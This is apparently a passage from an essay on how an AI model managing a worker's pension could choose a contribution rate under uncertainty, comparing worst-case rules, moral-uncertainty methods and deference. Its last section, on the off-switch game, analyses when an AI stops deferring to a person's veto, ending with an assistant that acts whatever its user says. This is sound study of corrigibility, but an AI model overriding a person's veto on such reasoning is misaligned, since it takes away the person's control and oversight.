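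Gilboa and Schmeidler offer the rule partly as an explanation of why people prefer bets with known odds, and their theorem derives the set C from the decision maker's preferences. This is of limited help to a developer, who has no such preferences to start from and must choose C before the AI can rank anything. Once C is chosen, though, the developer can use the theorem to predict what the AI's choices will be like. In particular, an AI that is allowed to use lotteries will again leave the rate unchanged with probability 3/4 and raise it a little with probability 1/4. This lottery is worth 5.25 under both explanations, so its value doesn't depend on q.

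### Less extreme rules

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores an action by giving weight α to its worst value and 1 − α to its best. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it counts only the best value. In the table, leaving the rate alone scores 6 − 2α, raising it a little scores 9 − 6α, and raising it a lot scores 12 − 12α. The AI therefore raises the rate a lot if α is below 0.5, raises it a little if α is between 0.5 and 0.75, and leaves it alone if α is above 0.75. The worker's behaviour is no more help in setting α than in setting q.

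The *smooth-ambiguity rule* considers every probability in the range instead of only the worst one. It calculates an action's expected value under each, applies a function that gives low results more weight than high ones, and averages the answers. Suppose q is either 0.3 or 0.7 and the AI thinks these equally likely. The small rise has expected values of 7.2 and 4.8, and the large rise 8.4 and 3.6. Both average 6, so any extra weight on low results favours the small rise. Leaving the rate unchanged gives 4.6 and 5.4, and both its lower and its higher figure are worse than the small rise's. The drawback is that the AI must also judge how likely each value of q is, and anyone who objected to inventing a probability for q will probably object to inventing these too.

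### When data answer part of the question

The worker's case is extreme because the data provide no evidence about which column is correct. More often, data narrow the possibilities without settling the question. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if even unlimited data would only confine it to a range.

Christensen and colleagues separate the questions that data can settle from those that data cannot. For each possible answer to the first kind, they find each action's largest regret across the possible answers to the second. They then average each action's largest regrets, using the probabilities that the data support, and choose the action with the lowest average.

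The AI might learn from bank statements how tight the worker's budget is, even if they could not show whether she had chosen her pension rate deliberately. Suppose the statements so far suggest that a loose budget and a tight one are equally likely. If she did choose deliberately, a small rise has a regret of 1 on a loose budget and 5 on a tight one, and a large rise has regrets of 2 and 10, respectively. These average to the 3 and 6 in the original table. The regrets under the mistake explanation are still 8, 3 and 0.

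| Action | Largest regret, loose budget | Largest regret, tight budget | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Raise it a little | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Raise it a lot | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The small rise is still best, but its score is 4 instead of 3. The AI would have missed this difference if it had filled in the table using only the average budget, because the explanation that causes the most regret changes with the budget.

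In a closer case, this can change the decision. Christensen and colleagues used 14 randomised trials of job training from several countries to ask whether to offer a programme to young men in Germany in 2010. They assumed that the effect in Germany could differ from the effect in a trial by at most a constant times the difference between the two populations. Each trial then puts a lower and an upper limit on the German effect, and the tightest limits apply. The rule recommended against the programme when they treated the trial estimates as exact, but in favour of it when they averaged over the statistical error in the estimates.

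The reason is that the two highest lower limits, from an American and a Brazilian trial, were −0.319 and −0.330, a difference smaller than the average standard error of 0.034. The larger of two uncertain numbers tends to be higher than either estimate suggests, so the programme's worst case was probably less bad than it looked. For young women, both methods favoured the programme.

Applying the worst-case rules to such problems can be unhelpful. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, using normally distributed estimates that may not reveal which is better even in large samples. They prove that a maximin policymaker keeps the status quo whatever the data, as in Savage's ladder example. Minimax regret does use the data. But if the range of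 possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many decision rules minimise maximum regret, and all of them choose at random for some data. These rules can lead to quite different policies from the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the rule that randomises least, since a government may find it hard to choose a policy at random.

They also proved that ruling out dominated options does not help, because every decision rule in their setting, however odd, is undominated. If the data are consistent with a policy being either beneficial or harmful, a rule that adopts it more often does better if the policy is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. A developer who wants the AI to act sensibly on partial evidence therefore has to defend a particular attitude to the worst case.

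### Objections to worst-case rules

Both maximin and minimax regret can let one far-fetched explanation determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a third column to the table, in which the worker fears being poor in old age above all else. In this column, leaving the rate unchanged is worth −20, a small rise −10 and a large rise −1. Both rules now lead to the large rise, since under minimax regret the largest regrets become 19, 9 and 6 respectively. The result is the same whether the new explanation has a one in ten or a one in ten million chance of being true.

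Puppe and Schlag (2006) offer a partial solution to this problem with maximin. The mathematician John Milnor gave a set of axioms for the rule in 1954. Puppe and Schlag show that these axioms still lead to maximin if the payoffs possible in different states of the world overlap. But if every possible payoff in some states is worse than every possible payoff in the others, the axioms allow the bad states to be ignored. The third column meets this condition, so the AI could ignore it. However, adding 20 to each number in that column would create an overlap without changing the worker's preferences within it, so whether the AI may ignore the column depends on an arbitrary zero point.

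Maxmin expected utility handles this better, by limiting the probability of the far-fetched column. If that column gets at most 1 percent and the other two share the rest as before, the lowest expected values are about 4.4 for leaving the rate unchanged, 4.7 for the small rise and 3.6 for the large one, so the small rise is still the best choice. But someone has to choose the 1 percent, and the case for caution began with the objection that such numbers are invented.

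The same complaint applies to the range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the upper end is 0.75 instead, the AI leaves the rate unchanged, by 4.6 to 4.5, and if it is 0.45, the AI raises the rate a lot. Real applications have this problem too. In their job-training example, Christensen and colleagues had to use a constant ten times as large as in the earlier study they were following, because with the smaller value the limits from different trials contradicted each other.

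A range is still easier to defend than a single number. People who disagree about whether q is 0.4 or 0.6 might accept that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and they can check whether the choice stays the same when the range changes. In the table, the small rise remains the best choice for ranges centred on 0.5 until they are wider than 0.25 to 0.75. Yata (2023) does a similar check in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* for a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. Officials had scored 293 villages and built schools in 132 of them, mostly the highest-ranking, and Yata asked whether to extend the programme to the top-ranked fifth of the remaining villages. The answer depends on how quickly the benefits of a school might change with a village's score, which he had to assume. Under minimax regret, the better choice was not to extend the programme, for a plausible range of assumptions.

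Worst-case rules can also sacrifice too much for a small improvement in the guarantee. Savage describes an example by the statistician Herman Rubin, in which someone must estimate the bias of a coin from a large number of tosses. The obvious estimate is the proportion of heads, and the minimax estimate moves this slightly towards one half to reduce the largest possible expected squared error. With 100,000 tosses, the reduction is less than 1 percent, and the minimax estimate is better only if the coin is very nearly fair. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the obvious estimate is about 3.5 percent better, and if the coin always lands heads, only the obvious estimate is exactly right. Few people would choose the minimax estimate unless they had reason to think the coin almost fair, which is a judgement of probability.

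Another objection applies only to minimax regret. Suppose the AI finds that it could also put every spare pound of the worker's pay into her pension. This is worth −10 if she needs the cash and 16 if inertia has held her back.

| Action | Preference | Mistake | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Raise it a little | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
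| Raise it a lot | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Put in everything | −10 | 16 | – | 16 |

The AI does not choose the new option, but adding it switches the AI's choice from a small rise in the rate to a large one. Letting the AI choose by lottery reduces this effect but does not remove it. Before the new option was added, an AI that could use lotteries chose the small rise for certain. It now chooses the large rise with probability 2/3 and the small rise with probability 1/3, which gives a largest regret of 5.

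Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff, and compares such a switch to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. He accepts that the objection rules out minimax regret as a definition of the best action, but thinks it can still serve as a rule of thumb. The switch also looks less strange when a group makes it, since a banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that it could have goose. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses this sensitivity to extra options to identify when a decision maker perceives ambiguity.

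Neither defence helps the worker much. Her finances after a small rise are the same whether or not the AI could have put in everything, so she has no reason to want a different rate because of an option that nobody would take. She might also worry that a pension provider could get larger contributions by adding an extreme plan to the menu. Maximin and maxmin expected utility avoid this problem because the value they assign to an action does not depend on what else is available. However, they violate the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility, which is why an AI using maxmin expected utility can prefer tossing a coin between two actions to choosing either one outright.

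## Weighing the explanations against each other

An AI could also weight each explanation by its plausibility and choose the action that does best on balance. This is the standard approach in the philosophy of *moral uncertainty*, which asks how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) as "maximising expected choiceworthiness", where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends an action. In the worker's case, the explanations replace the moral theories, and the numbers in each explanation's column replace choiceworthiness.

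One of their cases, like hers, is about a person's own good. Rebecca thinks it equally likely that a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with almost as much pleasure as the first and almost as much self-realisation as the second. MacAskill and colleagues think she should obviously take the middle path, although it is not the best on either theory. The worker's small rise is a much poorer compromise. It secures half of what the AI's choice could gain her under the preference explanation and five-eighths under the mistake explanation, so the case for it depends on how the explanations are weighted.

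### Expected value

Here q is again the probability that the preference explanation is correct. The large rise has the highest expected value when q is below 0.5, the small rise when q is between 0.5 and 0.625, and leaving the rate alone when q is above 0.625. At q = 0.4, leaving the rate alone is worth 4.8, the small rise 6.6 and the large rise 7.2, so the AI chooses the large rise.

This rule avoids several faults of the worst-case rules. Adding 10 to every number in the preference column adds 10q to the expected value of every action, so the position of the zero no longer affects the choice. Adding an action that the AI doesn't choose cannot change its choice among the others. An explanation with a one in ten million chance of being true has almost no influence, as long as the numbers in its column are of ordinary size.

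The small rise is best only in a narrow range of q because it is only slightly better than a fair coin toss between the two extreme actions, which is just as good under the preference explanation and only 1 point worse under the mistake explanation. If the small rise were worth 7 under the mistake explanation instead of 9, it would not have the highest expected value at any q. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, count this as a weakness of maximising expected value, because the rule tends to select extreme actions over ones that are tolerable under every theory. I doubt it is a weakness here. If the numbers already include any hardship the worker would suffer, choosing the small rise when it is worth 7 would mean accepting a lower average for her just to avoid the extremes.

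MacAskill and colleagues assume that the decision maker has precise probabilities. They think that if the probabilities are vague, we should depart from expected value in whatever way we would for vague probabilities about ordinary facts. So their argument is compatible with maxmin expected utility, and it doesn't help an AI that can only place q between 0.3 and 0.7.

### The comparison problem

Calculating expected value means adding points from one column to points from the other, which requires a common scale that we can't get from the worker's behaviour. Even if someone chose among gambles with perfect consistency, and we knew that she chose rationally, her choices would determine everything about her reward function except its zero and its unit. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same problem in comparing moral theories. A theory can imply that one difference in choiceworthiness is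 twice as large as another without implying how either compares with a difference in a rival theory.

Suppose we multiply the preference column by a positive number k. The large rise then beats the small rise if

k × q/(1 − q) < 1

and the small rise beats leaving the rate if the same product is below 5/3. The unit and the probability matter only through this product, so doubling the unit has exactly the same effect as doubling the odds on the preference explanation. At q = 0.4 the odds are 2/3. The AI therefore raises the rate a lot if k is below 1.5, raises it a little if k is between 1.5 and 2.5, and leaves it alone if k is above 2.5. Doubling the column moves the AI from the large rise to the small one, which is now worth 7.8 against 7.2 for each of the others.

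Maximin also switches to the small rise when the preference column is doubled. But expected value was supposed to replace an arbitrary attitude to the worst case with a judgement of how likely each explanation is. A developer who argues carefully for q = 0.4 but picks the unit casually still relies on an arbitrary choice.

A free unit also lets an unlikely explanation determine the AI's choice. Suppose the AI gives a one in a million chance to the explanation that any cut in the worker's take-home pay would ruin her life. In that column, it gives either rise a score of −10 million and no rise a score of 0. This takes 10 points off the expected value of each rise, so the AI leaves the rate alone. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer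 but devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them.

Fanaticism may not always be wrong. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless or too timid about tiny chances of huge stakes, or else inconsistent across choices. But the insect case is at least based on a count of insects, while the −10 million comes only from a choice of unit.

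### Putting the columns on one scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a remedy called *range normalisation*, which needs no information about units. It sets the worst available action in each column to 0 and the best to 1.

| Action | Preference | Mistake | Score at q = 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Raise it a little | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Raise it a lot | 0 | 1 | 0.600 |

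The AI raises the rate a lot, and doubling either original column makes no difference. The one-in-a-million explanation can now change a score by only about a millionth.

Andrew Sepielli objected that the method is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the average action and the best one. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to a similar rule for combining people's preferences. MacAskill and colleagues agree with both, and argue instead for *variance normalisation*, which equalises the spread of each column's values around their average. They think only this gives each theory "equal say", meaning influence in proportion to its probability. The standard deviation is 2.45 for the preference column and 3.30 for the mistake column. Subtracting each column's average, dividing by its standard deviation and weighting by q = 0.4 gives scores of −0.30 for leaving the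 rate, 0.12 for the small rise and 0.18 for the large rise.

| Scale | Large rise if q is below | Leave the rate if q is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original table | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Preference column doubled | 0.333 | 0.455 |
| Equal range | 0.429 | 0.556 |
| Equal variance | 0.426 | 0.553 |
| Equal gap, average to best | 0.450 | 0.577 |
| Equal gap, average to worst | 0.409 | 0.536 |

Between the two thresholds, the AI chooses the small rise. The four normalised scales lead to different choices only when q is about 0.41 to 0.45 or about 0.54 to 0.58, so the arbitrariness matters less in this table than Sepielli's objection implies.

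A bigger problem is that normalisation can discard information we have. Suppose the worker's bank statements show that she has plenty of cash, so the large rise would be only a minor annoyance even if she prefers 3 percent. We might then shrink the preference column to 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Range normalisation stretches it back to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the AI gives the annoyance the same weight as a missed rent payment.

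In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) reduce this problem by averaging the variance over all the situations an agent meets. A theory then has more influence on decisions that matter more than usual by its own standards. They trained agents in small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. Utilitarianism counted every harm, while a form of deontology counted only harms the agent caused. With variance normalisation, utilitarianism had more influence on the agent's choices as the number of people on the track increased.

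In another version, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism ranked pushing the man first, while deontology ranked it last and doing nothing first. An agent using variance normalisation diverted the trolley when the two theories had similar weights, even though neither theory ranked that action first.

Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent the option of triggering a "doomsday", worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never triggered it, but in many cases where it would previously have diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. The doomsday option spread out the utilitarian values much more than the deontological ones, so dividing each theory's values by their spread gave less weight to the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley.

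The same thing can happen in the worker's case. Suppose the AI could also cash in her pension and pay a heavy penalty, which is worth 0 under the preference explanation and −12 under the mistake explanation. Leaving her rate unchanged is better under both. But adding this option widens the range of the mistake column from 8 to 24, and at q = 0.4 the normalised scores become 0.80 for leaving the rate unchanged, 0.725 for the small rise and 0.60 for the large one. An option that nobody would take has moved the AI from the large rise to no rise. Variance normalisation leads to the same switch.

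To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that no other option dominates. This removes the cash-in option, but it would not remove the plan to put every spare pound into the pension, worth −10 and 16, because that plan is best if the mistake explanation is true. At q = 0.5, adding that plan moves an AI that uses range normalisation from the small rise to the large one. So whoever lists the options can still influence the choice, as with minimax regret.

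### Acting on the likeliest explanation

An AI could avoid comparing the columns by acting on whichever explanation is most probable. At q = 0.4 that is the mistake explanation, so the AI raises the rate a lot. Once q passes 0.5 it leaves the rate unchanged, and it never chooses the small rise.

The result depends on how finely we divide the explanations, as MacAskill and colleagues point out about moral theories. Suppose we split the mistake explanation into status quo bias and inattention, each with a probability of 0.3. The preference explanation is now the likeliest, at 0.4, so the AI leaves the rate alone, although it still thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the worker would be better off at a much higher rate. A developer could get either answer by changing how the explanations are listed. Choosing the action most likely to be best solves this, since the large rise is best under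 both kinds of mistake.

Neither version takes account of how much is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which 100 miners are all in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves everyone, blocking the other drowns everyone, and ten die if neither is blocked. If you thought it 51 percent likely that the miners were in shaft A, acting on the most likely possibility would mean blocking shaft A and expecting 49 deaths, instead of the ten from blocking neither.

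### Parliaments

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's idea that a person can imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Because the delegates are imaginary, the person can suppose they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a minority. The person then does whatever receives the most votes, so an option with hardly any support never wins by luck.

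The worker's parliament might have 40 delegates for the preference explanation and 60 for the mistake explanation. Without a deal, the lottery leaves the rate alone with probability 0.4 and raises it a lot with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 2.4 on average to the preference delegates and 8.8 to the mistake delegates. The small rise is worth 3 to the preference delegates and 9 to the mistake delegates, so they all vote for it.

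If deals have to name a single action, the delegates agree on the small rise only when q is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the mistake delegates do better in the lottery, and their majority raises the rate a lot. Above 0.5, the preference delegates refuse the deal and the rate stays the same. An AI using expected value on the original table chooses the small rise when q is between 0.5 and 0.625. Both rules can lead to compromise, but almost never at the same probabilities.

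The outcome depends heavily on the details of the voting. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a scheme called Nash voting, in which each theory has a voter trained to spend a budget of votes to that theory's advantage. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher weight won however many people were on the track, because both voters spent their whole budget on their theory's preferred action. The agent almost never took a compromise when one was available, though it occasionally did after training in which the voters weren't told which opponent they faced. The stakes had some effect on its choices when two trolley problems in a row shared one budget.

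A parliament can also have inconsistent preferences. Newberry and Ord give the standard example of three equally likely theories. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cannot happen with only two explanations of the worker's behaviour, but a realistic set would have more. An AI that reviewed her rate every year, comparing a different pair of options each time, could move from C to B, then to A, and then back to C.

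### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Nash's solution to such problems starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. It then picks the action that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. With each gain raised to the power of the explanation's probability, the worker's AI maximises

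(R₁(a) − d₁)^q × (R₂(a) − d₂)^(1 − q)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two columns and d₁ and d₂ are their values at the disagreement point. Doubling a column multiplies the score of every action by the same amount, and adding a constant changes the action's value and the disagreement point equally. So neither affects the choice.

Suppose that if the talks fail, each explanation's score is its lowest, 0 for the preference explanation and 4 for the mistake explanation. Measured from those scores, leaving the rate unchanged gives gains of 6 for the preference explanation and 0 for the mistake explanation, the small rise gives 3 and 5, and the large rise gives 0 and 8. The AI chooses the small rise because it is the only option whose two gains multiply to more than zero.

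The small rise seems to win too easily. It has the only positive product at every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the AI would choose it even when 99 percent sure of the mistake explanation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by allowing lotteries. The AI then chooses the small rise for certain only when q is between 0.375 and 0.5, and at q = 0.01 it chooses the large rise with a probability of about 0.97. Without lotteries, the rule can also fail to give any answer. If a third explanation made the small rise the worst action, all three products would be zero.

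The choice of disagreement point is more troubling, because it can determine the result by itself. In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if nobody signed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that explanations and theories don't really negotiate, so we have to choose a point that gives sensible results. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, it is already the best outcome under the preference explanation. Any rise would be worse under that explanation, so there is no deal and the AI leaves the rate alone.

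Adding options can also change the AI's choice under the worst-outcome version. The option of cashing in the pension lowers the mistake explanation's worst outcome from 4 to −12. At q = 0.4 the AI then leaves the rate alone, because any deal now looks like a large gain under the mistake explanation. Ignoring dominated options prevents this, but it doesn't exclude the plan to put in everything, which no other option dominates. That plan lowers the preference explanation's worst outcome to −10, and the AI then chooses the large rise.

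Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the rule treats risk. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by the explanations' probabilities. This makes the rule risk-averse about which explanation is true but risk-neutral about ordinary chance. At q = 0.4, the small rise scores 4.1, either extreme scores zero, and a fair coin toss between the extremes scores 3.6. The toss scores nearly as high as the small rise, even though it always leaves the worker at one of the extremes.

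Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different disagreement point. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split the money in proportion to the probability that each is the right one. Maximising expected value rarely leads to this split. In their example, a donor is 60 percent confident in a theory on which a deworming charity does five times as much good per dollar as a soup kitchen, and 40 percent confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d percent of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, so to maximise it she should give everything to deworming.

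In their "moral marketplace", each theory's representative instead owns a share of the money and trades only when both sides gain. For example, if one representative funds fertility treatment to create more happy people and another funds contraception to create fewer, their spending cancels out. Both do better by agreeing to buy malaria nets. For the worker, with q = 0.4 and a large rise that would put an extra £200 a month into her pension, £120 would go into the pension and she would keep £80, unless both representatives preferred another arrangement.

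When the options can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. The disagreement point is then the same lottery as in the parliament, and both of the worker's representatives prefer the small rise to it. If no agreement is possible, the AI can either hold the lottery or take the action most likely to win it. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave this open. One of them finds randomising plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

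The result of any kind of bargaining also depends on which decisions the AI considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give money to the homeless or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is torn between a theory on which the donation matters much more and one on which the killing does. If she treats the decisions separately, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them together, she follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it, which is far better by the standards of both.

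Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together everything she can decide on now, which for Jenny includes both choices. This is reasonable for people, who cannot plan their whole lives in one sitting. It gives less stable recommendations for an AI that manages someone's finances, because a more capable system could decide on more things at once. Replacing the worker's assistant with a better one might change her pension rate, even if both assistants had the same evidence about her.

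In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected value on a suitably normalised scale. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they thought neither approach was clearly better.

### Is the worker like a moral theory?

These methods come from a debate about what is right, whereas the AI's question is partly about a fact, namely whether the worker would choose 3 percent after careful thought. Researchers could study this in people like her, though they could not run a comparable study to test utilitarianism. If 400 out of 1,000 similar workers kept the low rate after an hour with a good adviser, 0.4 would be a fair starting estimate of q.

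But this evidence bears on q only if what she would choose after careful thought is what she really wants, and that is a normative assumption. MacAskill and colleagues would say that this mixture of factual and normative uncertainty makes no difference to the decision rule. They imagine Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat one. This seems right about the rule, but the difference still matters to a developer, because a larger study would improve only the factual part of the estimate.

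The common scale is also easier to defend in the worker's case than for moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues object to expected value partly because rival moral theories may have no shared unit, unlike casino bets, which are all in dollars. But both columns of the worker's table describe how well one woman's life goes. Someone who knew her could compare a month of struggling to pay the rent with a slightly poorer retirement, and financial advisers often make such comparisons.

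Taking the unit from something the two explanations agree on, such as that an extra £100 would be good for her, is not a reliable way to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues show the same problem with moral theories. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the worse-off, agree that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one. But if we use the value of saving a life as the common unit, the exchange rate between the theories depends on how long the people have already lived.

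Using £100 as the common unit has the same flaw. Suppose £100 in her hand is worth 2 points under the preference explanation and 1 under the mistake explanation, while £100 in her pension is worth 1 and 2 points respectively. With q = 0.4, the AI raises the rate a lot if the preference values are halved to make the cash equally valuable under both explanations, but only a little if they are doubled to make the pension money equally valuable. Someone still has to judge how the two lives compare, but that judgement can at least be better or worse informed, and a developer who can make it has little reason to normalise. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only where there is no fact about how the theories compare.

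Giving each explanation a fair share suits the worker's case poorly if there is a fact about what she wants. MacAskill and colleagues say that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If the preference explanation is false, nobody loses anything when the AI ignores it. Kaczmarek and colleagues find a compromise between moral theories more attractive than a well-judged gamble, but a compromise between a true account of the worker and a false one benefits her only as insurance against acting on the false one. Calculating expected value on an explicit scale already accounts for that benefit.

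However, there may be no fact to find. The worker may never have formed a view about saving, and what she would say after careful thought may depend on who was advising her. In that case, q measures how much importance the AI gives to her life now compared with her life in retirement. That is a value judgement rather than a probability, so no study would move it towards 0 or 1.

Bargaining makes more sense on this view, because the two sides are real stages of one person's life and each has a claim on her pay. The disagreement point is real too, because only her present self can fill in the form, and the rate stays at 3 percent if the two selves don't agree. Starting from that point gives her present self a veto over every rise. A developer who thinks this is unfair to her older self would have to choose a different starting point, such as the worst outcome for each self, which leads to the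 small rise.

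## Leaving the decision to the person

The AI could also propose a rate and let the worker decide. She knows things about her life that the AI does not, so letting her decide makes a good outcome more likely. She also has a right to make the decision, even if she gets it wrong, because it is about her pay and her old age. If the AI has good grounds for thinking that her answer is a mistake, the first reason weakens, but the second does not.

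### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the evidential reason precise. An AI is considering an action whose value to a person, compared with doing nothing, is U. The person knows U. The AI has only a probability distribution over U, and its sole aim is to benefit her. It can act without asking, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or stop it. In the paper, she stops the action by switching the AI off, but any veto has the same structure.

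Acting without asking has an expected value of E[U], and doing nothing has a value of 0. A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so proposing it has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Proposing is therefore at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This holds even if the AI is 99 percent sure the action is good, although it then gains little by asking.

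The inequality can fail when the person errs. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The gain from proposing, compared with the better of the two alternatives, is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the AI already knows U, it has nothing to learn from her answer, and proposing is optimal only if she never errs. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

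Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how quickly her willingness to allow an action rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is the AI's expected loss if she overruled it at random. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

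A developer could make an AI defer more by making it less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### The worker's veto

Suppose the AI proposes the large rise and the worker can veto it, which would leave her rate at 3 percent. The rise is 6 points worse for her than no change under the preference explanation and 8 points better under the mistake explanation. If she always vetoed correctly, deferring to her would be worth 6 points under the preference explanation and 12 under the mistake explanation. With a probability of 0.4 on the preference explanation, deferring would be worth 9.6 points on average, compared with 7.2 for raising the rate without asking.

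More realistically, she might veto the rise with probability 0.9 if it is bad for her and with probability 0.3 if it is good for her. Deferring is then worth

0.4 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12) = 7.92

This is still better than 7.2. We can add deference to the decision table, using its average value under each explanation.

| Action | Preference explanation | Mistake explanation |
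|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 6 | 4 |
| Raise it a little | 3 | 9 |
| Raise it a lot | 0 | 12 |
| Propose the large rise and accept a veto | 5.4 | 9.6 |

At these error rates, deferring has a higher value in both columns than the small rise does. It also has the highest worst-case value, 5.4, and the lowest maximum regret, 2.4. So maximin, minimax regret and expected value, which recommended three different actions in the original table, now all recommend deferring. An AI using expected value would defer whenever the probability q of the preference explanation was between about 0.31 and 0.90.

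The agreement depends on how often she errs. If c is the rate of correct vetoes and m the rate of mistaken ones, deferring is better than making the large rise without asking when

6 × q × c > 8 × (1 − q) × m

At q = 0.4 and c = 0.9, deferring is no longer worthwhile once m reaches 0.45. An AI using minimax regret returns to the small rise sooner, when m passes 0.375. A more confident AI also tolerates fewer errors. If q is 0.1, an AI using expected value stops deferring when m reaches 0.075.

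The choice of units matters here too. Doubling the values in the preference column raises the limit on m at q = 0.4 from 0.45 to 0.775, because a correct veto then prevents a loss twice as large. An AI that defers because of this calculation still relies on comparing the columns.

### What a veto means

A veto is more behaviour, and it can mean different things under the two explanations. If the worker needs the cash, she vetoes the rise because she cannot afford it. If she is attached to whatever rate is already in place, she may veto the rise just because it is a change. Veto probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 assume that a veto is three times as likely in the first case, which the payroll record cannot show. If the two probabilities were equal, her answer would give no information about which explanation is right, and deferring to her would amount to choosing at random between leaving the rate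 alone and raising it a lot. Choosing at random never has a higher expected value than taking the better of the two options.

The value of deferring depends on what the AI does if she does not reply. Suppose the AI writes that it will raise the rate on Friday unless she objects. An inert worker who would be better off saving more does nothing, so m is 0. If a worker who needs the cash always objects, deferring is worth 9.6. If the AI instead writes that it will raise the rate only if she agrees, the inert worker again does nothing, but now her silence blocks the increase. With m at 1, deferring is worth 4.8, the same as leaving the rate alone. The AI therefore needs to know how her planner responds to the wording of the question before it can tell what her response implies about her reward function.

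Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few misleading answers it can take to remove the incentive to defer. An assistant is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice, and considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If it is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth

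40.5 − 41ε

which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer could mislead the assistant because of a noisy line, or because she is deceiving it or herself. Neth's example is a little harsh, since Alice is as likely to reject a hotel she would love as one she would barely like. A person who errs mainly when little is at stake could err more often before deferring stopped paying. But Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant more confident.

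The example also shows how deferring differs from learning. Deferring means giving up the option to go ahead despite a veto. An assistant that kept that option could never expect to do worse by listening to Alice, provided that it maximises expected value, listening has no drawbacks of its own, and it is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But at an error rate of 2 percent, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

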